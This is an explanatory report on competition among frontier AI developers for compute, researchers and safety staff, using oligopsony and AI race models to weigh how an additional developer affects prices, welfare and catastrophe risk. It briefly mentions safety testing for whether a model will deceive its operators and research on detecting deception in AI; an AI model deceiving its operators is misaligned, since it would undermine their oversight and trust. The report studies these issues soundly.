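# Competition for Chips, Engineers and Safety Staff among Frontier AI Developers

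## What frontier developers buy, and from whom

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Training means running huge quantities of text, images and practice problems through thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The inputs are compute (the chips, with the memory, networking and data centres that run them), electric power, data and skilled people. Few companies buy these inputs on this scale, and they mostly buy them in the same markets, so when one company expands or a new one arrives, the others may pay more. How much more depends largely on how much the supply of each input grows when its price rises.

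### The developers in late 2026

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates the compute of five leading developers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are independent firms. Google DeepMind is part of Google, and Meta Superintelligence Labs is part of Meta, which owns Facebook. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, makes the Grok models and has belonged to the rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. The estimates are in H100 equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power.

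| Developer | Where its compute comes from | Compute in use, December 2025 (median estimate, H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rents, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | 1.74 million |
| Google DeepMind | Google's own data centres, many of them running chips that Google designs | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | Rents, mainly from Amazon and Google; many more suppliers since | 1.19 million |
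| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta's own data centres, plus some rented capacity | 1.00 million |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX's own data centres, chiefly in Memphis | 0.62 million |

The ranking of the top developers is uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% range for Google DeepMind, about 1.0 to 2.5 million, includes its entire range for OpenAI. Outsiders cannot see how Google and Meta divide their chips between frontier models and other uses.

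The count of five is also based on compute, and other measures give different numbers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) roughly estimates that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu AI train strong models with perhaps a tenth of the compute. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Its brief, *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), also found that eight developers offered the best performance available at some price, up from two over three years.

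Economists had expected fewer frontier developers. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve it more cheaply than several can. Training has a large one-time cost, each further use costs little, and scarce compute, data and talent keep newcomers out. They left room for a small group of producers and expected strong competition behind the frontier. In a revised draft the next spring, Korinek and Vipra (2024) judged that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were far ahead of everyone else, and thought it unclear whether Meta, Amazon or xAI could compete with them. Anthropic's best model came sixth in their table of leading laboratories, behind Mistral, Inflection and 01.AI.

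The leading pair has grown to five or eight developers, and no natural monopoly has formed. The argument about cost has held up better, because three of the five developers are part of much larger companies and the other two depend on outside investors and on machines owned by others.

### Owners, tenants and landlords

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent most of it from cloud companies, which buy the chips and house them in data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* traces OpenAI's supply to Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, and Anthropic's to Google and Amazon. Both developers apparently want to own more. OpenAI is reportedly planning a data centre in Georgia that could cost over $30 billion, according to *Anthropic signs USD 10 billion deal with Volta Infra* (The Paypers, 2026).

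Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Epoch AI found that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, largely because of these chips. Google DeepMind gets only part of that compute. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, as Epoch AI noted in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Google therefore sells scarce compute to Anthropic, which is one of the cloud business's largest customers and a direct competitor of Google DeepMind.

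SpaceX now also rents compute to rivals, including Anthropic and even Google. Its Colossus data centre in Memphis reportedly used less than half its capacity during 2025. In August 2026 Elon Musk briefly renamed an internal engineering chat "Sell compute because we can't compete", according to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (2026), which cites New York Times reporting.

In October 2026, Anthropic published the fullest public account of the position of a developer that rents computing power. The account was its S-1, the prospectus that an American company publishes before selling shares to the public. Anthropic uses four families of chips: Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium, and graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia and AMD. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts the total for the contracts named in the filing at roughly $800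 billion. That total mixes firm minimums with upper limits and estimates, so it is not a debt in the ordinary sense.

The terms of these contracts matter as much as the total. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum sums whether or not it uses the machines, and can leave only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. It can end the SpaceXAI contract on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. The long contracts also affect newcomers, because much of the capacity that suppliers will deliver into the early 2030s is already committed. A newcomer has to bid for the rest or persuade somebody to build more.

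### One training run, traced back to the power plant

If Anthropic starts a training run at the Monarch Compute Campus in West Virginia in 2028, its immediate supplier would be Nscale, a London company that began inside an Australian bitcoin-mining firm. Nscale has reportedly agreed to provide Anthropic with 460 megawatts of capacity there for six years (ITPro, *Reports*, 2026). Microsoft has signed for nearly three times as much at the same site, so the two companies already share a supplier.

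The machines will be Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. Nvidia designs the chips but owns no chip factories, so Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. TSMC prints circuits onto silicon wafers with lithography machines, and only the Dutch firm ASML can supply the most advanced ones. The processors also need memory, and AI chips use a fast kind called high-bandwidth memory, made of stacked memory chips. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. TSMC or a contractor then mounts the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin, densely wired base, a step called advanced packaging. Other firms build the packages into servers, which Nscale installs.

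The supply chain ends with electricity. Monarch's owners plan to generate up to 2 gigawatts on the site from natural gas, rising to 8, and to stay off the public grid. Most data centres cannot do this and must wait for a grid connection, which raises the question of who pays for new lines and substations. Anthropic has pledged to cover all the grid upgrades that its own data centres need, but is still working out what to do about capacity it leases in existing ones, IBTimes UK reported in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Musk said in October 2026 that power generation, cooling and related equipment held SpaceX back more than chip supply did, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Standart, in *Войната за изкуствения интелект става по-жестока от войната за Космоса* (2026).

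Google DeepMind's supply chain differs in the first few steps, because Google runs its own cloud and designs its own chips, called TPUs, with help from Broadcom. But TSMC makes the TPUs too, and they need the same kind of memory from the same three firms. TSMC also makes Amazon's and AMD's chips. Developers that use different clouds therefore still compete, through their suppliers, for chip manufacturing and memory. A newcomer that builds its own data centre doesn't have to wait for cloud capacity, but it still has to wait for chips.

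### Two kinds of staff

Frontier developers need skilled staff to use their chips. Capability staff are the researchers and engineers who make models more able. They design the model, assemble its training data, run small experiments to guess what will work at large scale, and keep a training run going across tens of thousands of chips as some of them fail. Safety staff try to make models less likely to cause harm. They test whether a model will help with a cyberattack or deceive its operators, train it not to, study its internal workings, and build systems to catch harmful behavior that training doesn't prevent.

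Safety research and commercial work overlap. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers grew partly out of safety research and also made chatbots far more useful, and so easier to sell.

Engineers and safety staff both take years to train. Many researchers begin with a doctorate, which commonly takes five years or so in the United States. They then need knowledge that comes from working on very large models, which universities can't easily teach because few organisations outside the industry can afford to train such models. Safety staff need much of the same grounding, and must also be able to tell a real hazard from an artefact of the test. Their field is younger and has fewer senior people to supervise beginners.

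A company can avoid the time it takes to train staff by hiring people whom others have trained. In November 2024, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had focused on "senior hires from top companies and theoretical physicists who learn fast," as quoted by Contrary Research. A senior hire leaves a gap at another technology company, quite possibly a rival, whereas a physicist leaves a gap in physics and enlarges the industry's pool of staff. Similarly, within machine learning, an experienced capability researcher can probably move into safety work in months, so the number of safety staff could grow fairly fast, but fewer people would be left working on capabilities.

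### The economic terms, in plain words

Supply elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity supplied rises when the price rises by one percent. If rents in a city jump, the number of flats will be about the same a month later because building takes longer than that, so supply is inelastic in the short run. Over ten years, the same jump may lead builders to add whole new districts. The OECD lists "inelastic supply curves" among the features of the market for AI chips and the equipment that makes them, and buyers plan ahead accordingly. Anthropic told investors that it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and that compute bought at short notice typically costs more per unit.

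A price-taker is a buyer whose purchases are too small to change the price. Someone buying a carton of milk is a price-taker because the supermarket charges the same whether or not she buys it. So is a student who rents a few chips for a weekend, but a company that orders a gigawatt of chips can affect their price.

An oligopsony is a market with only a few buyers, each of which can move the price (with a single buyer, it is a monopsony). In a valley of peach farms with three canneries, for example, the farmers must sell to one of the three because the fruit would spoil on a long journey. Each cannery knows that buying more peaches will raise the price of all the peaches it buys, so it buys somewhat fewer and pays less than a peach is worth to it, a difference called the markdown.

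The AI chip market has few large buyers and few sellers. Nvidia's four or five largest customers brought in about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to disclosures that Epoch AI collected. Nvidia has few rivals and can decide which customer gets chips first, so it and its large customers bargain over the price. Buyers may have more power in the market for junior researchers, who sell their labour individually to a short list of employers. They have less power over famous researchers, whom they may court in person, as Mark Zuckerberg did in 2025 when he hand-delivered soup to some of those he wanted at Meta.

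The last two terms, partial and general equilibrium, describe how far an analysis follows the effects of a change. If a large hospital opens in a small town and hires two hundred nurses, a partial-equilibrium analysis works out how much nurses' pay rises, holding everything outside the market for nurses fixed. A general-equilibrium analysis lets everything else change too. Care homes lose nurses and raise their fees, people moving to the town push up rents, and higher rents make the next nurse harder to recruit. Partial-equilibrium analysis is simpler and often good enough, but it becomes risky when the new employer is large relative to the town. The AI industry, whose yearly investment is approaching $1 trillion, is in roughly that position.

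### What changes when another developer arrives

The entry of a new developer raises separate questions about input prices, safety and welfare, which is the sum of gains and losses across developers, suppliers, employees and users. If a newcomer's hiring raises the pay of every researcher, rivals lose the same amount that researchers gain, and in the simplest case society as a whole loses nothing. Economists call an effect that works only through prices a pecuniary externality. Safety differs because the harm may fall on people who took no part in these transactions.

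The fixed-pool assumption is that the industry's total inputs do not grow when a developer enters, so whatever the newcomer gets, others lose. The own-resources assumption is that the newcomer brings its own inputs and takes none from rivals. Which is closer to the truth depends on how elastic supply is, and that may differ for chips, engineers and safety staff.

Time is the main limit on chip supply. A large enough order can get a new factory built, but construction takes years. In the meantime, frontier developers can outbid other users, since the five of them together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Supply therefore looks more elastic to them than it is for the world as a whole, but this will not last if their compute keeps growing faster than everyone else's. In Epoch AI's illustration, two developers start with 20% of the world's compute and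 quadruple their compute every year, while the world total, including theirs, triples. Within five years they hold about 80%. Developers can also get some facilities from other industries. Bitdeer, a bitcoin miner, plans to convert several American mining sites to AI work.

A chip helps only the laboratory that gets it, but a researcher who changes employer may spread knowledge through the industry, even if the hire adds nobody to it. The researcher brings methods to the new laboratory, and the colleagues left behind still know them. This is good for users who want better models sooner, but whether it is good for safety depends on which methods spread.

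The sums are smaller for safety staff, and pay is probably not the only thing that matters to them. Some will refuse to work for an employer they distrust, and a newcomer with a different reputation might attract people who would otherwise have stayed at a university. But a newcomer also adds work, because much safety work has to be repeated for each model. Someone must test a sixth developer's system even if five others have already tested theirs, and if the number of testers has not grown, each model gets fewer of them.

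## Theory: what one more buyer does to input prices and welfare

When a third developer starts buying chips in a market with only two buyers, some of the chips it gets would otherwise have gone to the other two, and the rest would not have been made. Cournot oligopsony, the standard model of a market with few buyers, can be used to calculate how many chips fall into each group and whether society gains. It is a partial-equilibrium model named after the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, who in 1838 studied firms that compete by choosing quantities.

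### The few-buyers model

Suppose N developers buy one input, such as compute, and each unit is worth v to whichever developer has it. Sellers use their cheapest factories and sites first, so the price has to rise before they will supply more. The supply price is

w = w0 + cX

where X is the total that all developers buy, w0 is the price at which the first unit comes onto the market, and c is the amount by which each further unit raises the price. All buyers pay the same price.

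A developer that buys x units earns (v − w)x. One more unit brings in v − w, but it also adds c to the price of each of the x units the developer is already buying. The developer therefore stops when the gain and the extra cost are equal:

v − w = cx

A price-taker ignores the right-hand side and keeps buying until the price reaches v. *Monopsony Power in the Labor Market* (Azar and Marinescu, 2024) sets out the same condition for employers.

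The developers are identical, so each buys the same amount and X = Nx. Putting this into the supply price gives v − w0 − cNx = cx, and therefore

X = [N/(N + 1)] × (v − w0)/c

The last term, (v − w0)/c, is the total amount price-takers would buy. A single developer buys half as much, two together buy two thirds as much, and three together buy three quarters as much.

Dividing the stopping condition by the price gives a rule for the markdown. On this supply curve the elasticity is w/(cX), so

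(value − price)/price = buyer's share ÷ supply elasticity

For a developer that buys a third of the supply, a unit is worth about 7% more than its price if the elasticity of supply is 5, and 67% more if it is 0.5. Azar and Marinescu report this range of elasticities for the supply of labour to whole markets, across the studies they reviewed. They also show that the average markdown, weighted by buyers' shares, equals the Herfindahl-Hirschman index divided by the elasticity (with shares as fractions, so the index is at most 1). Going from two equal developers to three lowers the index from 0.5 to 0.33, which reduces the average markdown by a third if the elasticity stays the same. The elasticity is much harder to estimate than the number of developers is to count, but it matters more, because moving from one end of its range to the other changes the markdown tenfold.

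In the model, every unit sells at one price. Famous researchers negotiate their pay individually, so a laboratory can offer one of them more without giving everyone a rise, at least while colleagues don't know about the offer. This gives the laboratory less reason to limit its hiring.

The model also assumes that developers choose quantities and the price adjusts. If they bid on price instead, and the jobs are identical, two employers are enough to remove the markdown, because either could win every worker by offering slightly more. Buying chips looks closer to the quantity version, since developers commit to capacity a year or more ahead. Hiring looks more like bidding, but the jobs are not identical. A safety researcher who distrusts a laboratory won't move there for 1% more pay, and Azar and Marinescu explain that such preferences leave employers some power over pay even when they compete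 on pay.

### A third developer arrives

Let v = 10, w0 = 2 and c = 1. The example and its numbers are illustrative and do not come from a published study. The numbers could stand for any currency and any unit of compute.

| Developers | Price | Total use | Use per developer | Profit per developer, before entry costs | Total surplus | Surplus after outside harm of 3 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
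| 1 | 6.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 16.00 | 24.00 | 12.00 |
| 2 | 7.33 | 5.33 | 2.67 | 7.11 | 28.44 | 12.44 |
| 3 | 8.00 | 6.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 30.00 | 12.00 |
| 4 | 8.40 | 6.40 | 1.60 | 2.56 | 30.72 | 11.52 |

Total surplus is what the units are worth to developers minus what it costs sellers to supply them. It excludes the cost of setting up a developer and the harm in the last column, both discussed below.

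When the third developer arrives, the price rises from 7.33 to 8 and each incumbent cuts its use from 2.67 units to 2. The newcomer uses 2 units, but total use rises by only 0.67, from 5.33 to 6. Two thirds of what the newcomer buys would otherwise have gone to its rivals. The example therefore lies between the fixed-pool and own-resources assumptions, somewhat nearer to the fixed pool.

Total surplus rises by 1.56, from 28.44 to 30. All of this gain comes from the extra 0.67 units, which are worth 10 each and cost sellers between 7.33 and 8 each to supply. Moving a unit from one developer to another doesn't change total surplus, because both value it at 10.

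### When a higher price is only a transfer

When the third developer arrives, the two incumbents together lose 6.22, far more than society gains. Of that loss, 2.67 goes to the sellers, because the incumbents still buy 4 units in total and pay 0.67 more for each. This transfer is the pecuniary externality, and it does not change total surplus.

Other models of entry treat such payments the same way. De Pinto, Goerke and Palermo (2024), in *Business Stealing + Economic Rent = Insufficient Entry?*, surveyed the models in which too few firms enter an industry and found the same mechanism behind most of them. The firms pay someone a rent, meaning more than it takes to get the input supplied. According to the survey, this rent cuts profits and so deters entry, but is neutral for welfare.

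In total surplus, a pound that moves from a developer to a junior researcher counts the same as one that moves to a chip company's shareholders. Many people would weigh the two differently. That is a disagreement about fairness, which the model can't settle.

A price rise can also cause a real loss if it moves an input away from someone whose use of it was worth more to the public than they could pay. Suppose a university group studies how to detect deception in AI models and publishes everything it finds. Its work may be very valuable to people who never pay for it. If a new developer outbids the group for chips, the chips may go to a less valuable use, and the loss is the research the group can no longer do.

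### Why too many developers may enter

A frontier developer has to pay setup costs before it trains anything. In the example, the third developer earns 4 before setup costs, so it will enter if they are less than 4. Society gains only 1.56 before setup costs, so it benefits from entry only if they are less than that. If they are between 1.56 and 4, the developer enters and society loses.

The newcomer earns more than it contributes because it earns 2 on every unit it uses, including units its rivals would have used profitably. It has no reason to subtract their loss from its own gain.

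Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, proved the general result for firms that sell the same product. They assumed that each new firm raises the industry's total output but lowers the output of every existing firm (the business-stealing effect), and that the price stays above the cost of making one more unit. Under these assumptions, free entry brings in too many firms. Since firms come in whole numbers, there can occasionally be too few, but never by more than one.

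The excess can be large. In Mankiw and Whinston's linear example, seven firms enter when three would be best, and twenty-six enter when eight would be. The few-buyers example replaces their falling demand curve with a rising supply curve but otherwise matches theirs, so the same figures apply. If entry costs 1, three developers are best and seven enter. The four extra developers raise total use from 6 to 7 but spend 4 on entry, and surplus after entry costs falls from 27 to 24.5.

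This argument depends on developers being able to influence the price. Mankiw and Whinston found that if firms become price-takers once they enter, then, ignoring the constraint that the number of firms must be whole, free entry produces the right number of them, even though newcomers still take business from incumbents. A price-taker has already bought every unit worth more to it than the price, so the last units it gives up to a newcomer were earning it almost nothing.

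Too few developers may enter when models differ, because a newcomer whose model does something that no other model does well may benefit its users by more than it can charge them. In *Free entry versus socially optimal entry*, Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras (2014) extended the excess-entry result to industries with limited economies of scale, but they also showed that there are always too few firms when entry leads rivals to produce more. A large order from a new AI developer might conceivably have a similar effect by paying for a chip factory that lowers costs for everyone, although the ever-rising supply curve in the example rules that out.

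### Fixed supply and fully elastic supply

With two incumbents, the newcomer in the example above takes two thirds of its units from them whatever the slope c. One would expect this share to be larger when supply is less elastic, but it stays constant because the example assumes that every unit is worth the same to a developer, however many it has.

More realistically, extra compute is worth less to a developer the more it already has. In a second illustrative example, a developer's first units are worth almost 10, and the value of a further unit falls by 1 with each unit it holds. The developers are price-takers, and initially two of them buy 3 units each at a price of 7.

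If supply is fixed at 6 units, a third developer's entry raises the price to 8 and leaves each developer with 2 units. If supply is fully elastic at a price of 7, the newcomer buys 3 units, the two incumbents keep their 3 each, and total use rises to 9. These limiting cases are the fixed-pool and own-resources assumptions, respectively, and most real inputs lie between them.

Even with fixed supply, the newcomer's entry creates value because the incumbents give up their least useful units and the newcomer puts them to its own best uses. The incumbents lose 5 between them, sellers gain 6 and the newcomer earns 2, so total surplus rises by 3 before entry costs. Since the newcomer earns less than it adds, it won't enter when entry costs exceed the gain to society.

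Cutler, Huckman and Kolstad (2009), in *Input Constraints and the Efficiency of Entry*, studied a real case of entry where the supply of skilled people was nearly fixed. Until 1996, Pennsylvania hospitals needed the state's approval to start offering heart bypass surgery. After the state dropped this rule, the number of hospitals offering the operation rose from 43 to 63 by 2003. Heart surgeons take many years to train, so their number could not grow as quickly.

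The number of operations stayed roughly flat for several years. The new hospitals took patients from existing ones, and work moved from worse surgeons to better ones. Cutler and colleagues estimated that the lives saved were worth roughly as much as the new programmes cost to set up, about $13 million each, so entry left welfare roughly unchanged. They had predicted the shift towards better surgeons because the best surgeons are in the least elastic supply. A hospital with few competitors therefore limits its use of them most, and a new hospital finds it worthwhile to bid for them.

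Fixed supply may not be the only reason the total stayed flat in the study, because bypass operations across the United States fell from 552,000 in 1997 to 424,000 in 2003 as less invasive treatment spread. Quality is also unusually easy to measure in surgery, by the share of patients who die. A new developer that put underused researchers to better work might produce a gain like the one in Pennsylvania, but outsiders would find it much harder to see.

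Buyer power can reduce welfare most when supply elasticity is moderate, even though markdowns are largest when supply is inelastic. Townsend (2026), in *Monopsonistic Distortions under Elastic Labor Supply*, shows this for a single employer, holding fixed the wage and the number of workers under competition. When supply is almost fixed, the employer can pay very little, but most workers stay anyway. When it is very elastic, the employer has hardly any power over pay. By his approximation, the loss peaks at an elasticity of 1, where it equals an eighth of the competitive wage bill, and is about 4% of that bill at elasticities of 0.1 and 10. But if more elastic supply also means that a competitive employer would hire more people, as it often would, the loss can keep growing as elasticity rises.

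The number of senior researchers can barely change within a year, which suggests that a new employer would mostly raise their pay and add little to the number working.

### When more compute harms outsiders

The surplus so far includes only gains to buyers and sellers. Suppose each unit of compute also does 3 worth of harm to people outside the trade, perhaps by making cyberattacks easier. The last column of the table subtracts this harm. The remaining surplus is 12 with one developer, 12.44 with two, 12 with three and 11.52 with four, so entry past the second developer lowers welfare even if setting up costs nothing.

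Buyer power reduces purchases, which is useful when purchases do harm. In this example, the best total is 5 units, where the value of the next unit minus its harm equals its supply cost. One developer buys 4 units, which is too few. Two developers buy a total of 5.33, which is slightly too many, and each additional developer moves the total further above 5.

The third developer raises surplus if the harm is below 2.33 per unit and lowers it if the harm is above that, so the table is not a basis for recommending a particular number of developers.

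If a regulator charges developers 3 per unit for the harm instead of limiting their number, each additional developer raises surplus, from 11.11 with two to 11.72 with three and 12 with four. With only two developers, however, surplus is lower with the charge than without it (11.11 against 12.44). The two were already buying less to keep the price down, and the charge cuts their use further, to 3.33 units. A regulator that set the charge as if the market were competitive would therefore set it too high.

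This result also depends on supply elasticity. If supply is fixed, a newcomer adds no units and so no harm of this kind, whereas if supply is fully elastic, everything it buys adds harm. Someone who worries mainly about total compute should therefore worry most about entry where supply is elastic, which is also where entry raises incumbents' input prices least. But harm may depend less on total compute than on how many developers there are and how much each one hurries, which race models study.

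### When the chip supplier sets the price

In the examples above, sellers take the market price as given. That assumption may be adequate for junior researchers, but it describes Nvidia poorly.

Suppose that one seller controls the whole supply in the first example and sets the price. Each unit is worth 10 to a developer, so the seller charges 10 or slightly less. It sells 8 units, the point at which supplying one more would cost it 10, and keeps the entire surplus of 32. Developers no longer underbuy, and a third developer has no reason to enter because it would earn nothing. Its entry would change neither the price nor the total sold. If each unit does outside harm of 3, surplus is 8, lower than in any row of the table.

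The seller's power causes no shortfall here because developers will pay 10 for any number of units. In practice, developers' own customers will probably pay less per unit as AI services become more plentiful. A powerful seller then limits sales to keep its price above cost, developers add their own margin, and the industry produces too little, a problem economists call double marginalisation.

Buyer power can help in that case. Demirer and Rubens (2025), in *Welfare Effects of Buyer and Seller Power*, modelled a buyer and a seller who bargain over a price. At a certain level of buyer power, the two sides' power cancels out and output is as high as if they were one firm. More buyer power raises output up to that level and lowers it beyond. The level is lower when the seller's costs rise steeply, because a buyer then gains more by buying less. It is higher when final customers are insensitive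 to price, because both firms can then add large margins.

Demirer and Rubens applied the model to Texas power plants that bought coal between 2005 and 2014. The plants held most of the bargaining power, averaging 0.75 on a scale where 1 means the buyer has all of it, but the study attributed about three quarters of the lost output to the mines' market power. Final demand was so inelastic that the plants would have needed even more bargaining power to offset that of the mines. So the size of Nvidia's largest customers doesn't by itself show that they are the ones holding back output. The model also leaves out investment, which is a serious gap for chips because a price well above today's cost may pay for the next design.

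A powerful seller can also overturn the excess-entry result. Basak and Mukherjee (2016), in *Social efficiency of entry in a vertically related industry*, studied a supplier that can make unlimited input at a constant unit cost and charges all buyers the same price. Each firm turns one unit of input into one unit of product, and final customers pay less as output grows. If the most any customer would pay is 10 and the supplier's unit cost is 2, their formulas give an input price of 6 with either two or three firms. The third firm earns 1 before entry costs but adds 1.72 to total surplus, because the supplier sells more at a profit and customers pay less. Too few firms may therefore enter, the opposite of the few-buyers example.

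The result changes when each further unit of output takes more input than the last. The supplier then raises its price each time a firm enters, and entry becomes excessive above a certain number of firms, about four when the supplier's cost is 2. Frontier AI may be closer to this case, since each improvement in a model tends to take much more compute than the one before.

Other models of a powerful supplier give partly similar results. *On the Effects of Downstream Entry*, which uses computer makers and their microprocessor supplier as an example, also found that a new buyer leaves the supplier's best price unchanged for a class of commonly assumed demand curves. With other demand curves, a new buyer can reduce total output and raise the price to consumers. Mukherjee, Broll and Mukherjee, in *The welfare effects of entry*, found that entry always raises welfare when the input market is very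 concentrated, even if the newcomer has higher costs than the incumbents. When suppliers compete more, a sufficiently inefficient newcomer lowers welfare. The case against another developer therefore looks stronger where it hires from many individual researchers than where it buys from one dominant supplier with spare capacity.

A supplier without spare capacity may keep the price below what developers would pay and decide for itself who gets the chips. If supply is again fixed at 6 units and the supplier holds the price at 7, three developers each want 3 units, so orders come to 9. If the supplier shares the chips equally, each developer gets 2, and together they pay 6 less than they would at a price of 8. If it fills the incumbents' orders first, the newcomer gets nothing, and society misses the gain of 3 from giving some of those chips to the newcomer, who values them more.

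The price stays at 7 in both cases, but the incumbents lose a third of their chips in one and none in the other. So a steady chip price is weak evidence that a newcomer took nothing from its rivals. Delivery times and the quantities each developer received are better evidence, though companies rarely publish them.

Suppliers also have a reason to want more customers. In the first example, sellers gain 3.78 when the third developer arrives, and the newcomer earns 4. If the sellers helped pay the newcomer's entry costs, entry could happen at any cost up to 7.78, although society gains only 1.56 before subtracting that cost. A seller that can already charge developers the full 10 has no such incentive. The incentive is strongest for a supplier whose existing customers are large enough to hold the price down, and such a supplier might invest in a new developer that no outside investor would back.

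## Theory: how the number of developers changes the split between speed and safety

The few-buyers model assumed that each unit of compute did the same harm to outsiders, whether two developers or four used the chips. Race models drop that assumption. In these models, several developers compete to be the first to build some very powerful AI, each can go faster by taking less care, and a catastrophe at any one of them hurts them all. An extra developer can then raise the risk even if the number of chips stays the same, because it changes how the existing developers divide their resources between speed and safety.

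### The first race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) contains the first formal model of this race. In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

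A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. Its AI also becomes more dangerous by ε, but this matters only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n teams. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

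se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If μ is larger than en, every team chooses total safety. A team in a crowded race will probably lose, so it has little reason to worry about how dangerous its own AI would be. With μ and e both equal to 1, the probability of disaster is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 80% with five.

In this model, disaster is more likely when all the teams know each other's capabilities. The most capable team then always wins, and it takes just enough risk to stop the runner-up from challenging it. Extra teams tend to narrow the gap between the best two, so the winner has to take more risk. With the same values of μ and e, the probability of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

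Extra teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take more risks, strong teams are more careful, and the strongest team wins. With more teams, the strongest is less likely to be weak. When e = 0.5 and capability matters little (μ = 1), the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a probability of disaster of 56% with two teams and 72% with five. When capability matters much more (μ = 6), the probability falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Adding teams therefore helps mainly where the risk is already small.

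Teams in this model don't compete for chips or engineers, because each team gets its capability for free and a new team's arrival doesn't change the capability of the others.

### Splitting a fixed pool

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms with scarce resources racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people can. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but slows the firm down. According to the paper's abstract, when a fixed industry pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and, once it arrives, is more likely to end in doom.

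A much simpler example, with invented numbers, shows why the split might change. In this example, a developer's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total spending on speed, and the chance that its AI is safe equals the share of its own budget that it spends on safety. The developer gains only if it wins and its AI is safe.

If a developer spends 1% more on speed, its chance of winning rises by about 0.5% when there are two equal developers, 0.67% when there are three, and almost 1% when there are very many. The increase is larger with more developers because each starts with a smaller chance of winning and has more to gain from its rivals. The extra 1% reduces safety by the same amount however many rivals there are, so developers with more rivals put more of their budget into speed. Each developer spends a third of its budget on speed when there are two developers, 40% when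 there are three, and 43% when there are four. Because of how the example defines safety, these are also the probabilities of catastrophe.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' second finding is that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only while the number of firms is below a critical level, above which firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. Neither the abstract nor the account from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the researchers work, gives this number.

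It can be rational for a firm to race to build AGI even when the expected value of building it is negative. Suppose safe AGI is worth 1 to the firm that builds it, every firm loses 3 in a catastrophe, and AGI causes a catastrophe 30% of the time. The firm that builds it gets 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 on average. A firm with no rivals would do better to build nothing and get 0. But if a rival will build AGI anyway, a firm that stays out gets −0.9 on average, which is worse than −0.2. As Dziuda put it, firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." More firms raise the chance of catastrophe, and in this example the value of building AGI turns negative once that chance passes 25%.

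The gap between −0.2 and −0.9 is 0.7, and it would still be 0.7 if every firm lost 300 in a catastrophe, because the shared loss cancels out. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, built a two-player model around this cancellation. In the model, a bigger catastrophe deters neither player and only widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the conditions under which players deploy AGI despite a negative expected value.

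The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that a firm's restraint does nothing to lower the risk. Suppose instead that a rival would take more care if nobody were chasing it, reducing the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 20%. If a catastrophe means a loss of 300, staying out now gives the firm −60, while racing gives −89.3 at best, so the size of the catastrophe does deter the firm. If the loss is 3, the firm would still race.

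Third, more resources per firm always bring AGI forward, but they increase the risk of doom only when the number of firms is above the critical number. Below it, extra resources can make AGI safer because, according to the Harris School of Public Policy, developers can then spend more on safety as well as capability. Dziuda therefore suggested limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

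The model leaves out input prices, but they matter. If a newcomer bids up the price of compute, every rival's budget buys less, much like a cut in resources. That should slow everyone down. Whether it also makes AGI safer would depend on which side of the critical number the industry is on, which is unknown.

### Developers that bring their own compute

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, instead assumed that each developer has its own compute, which doubles every six months whatever the others do, and that a newcomer starts with as much as everyone else. The race starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

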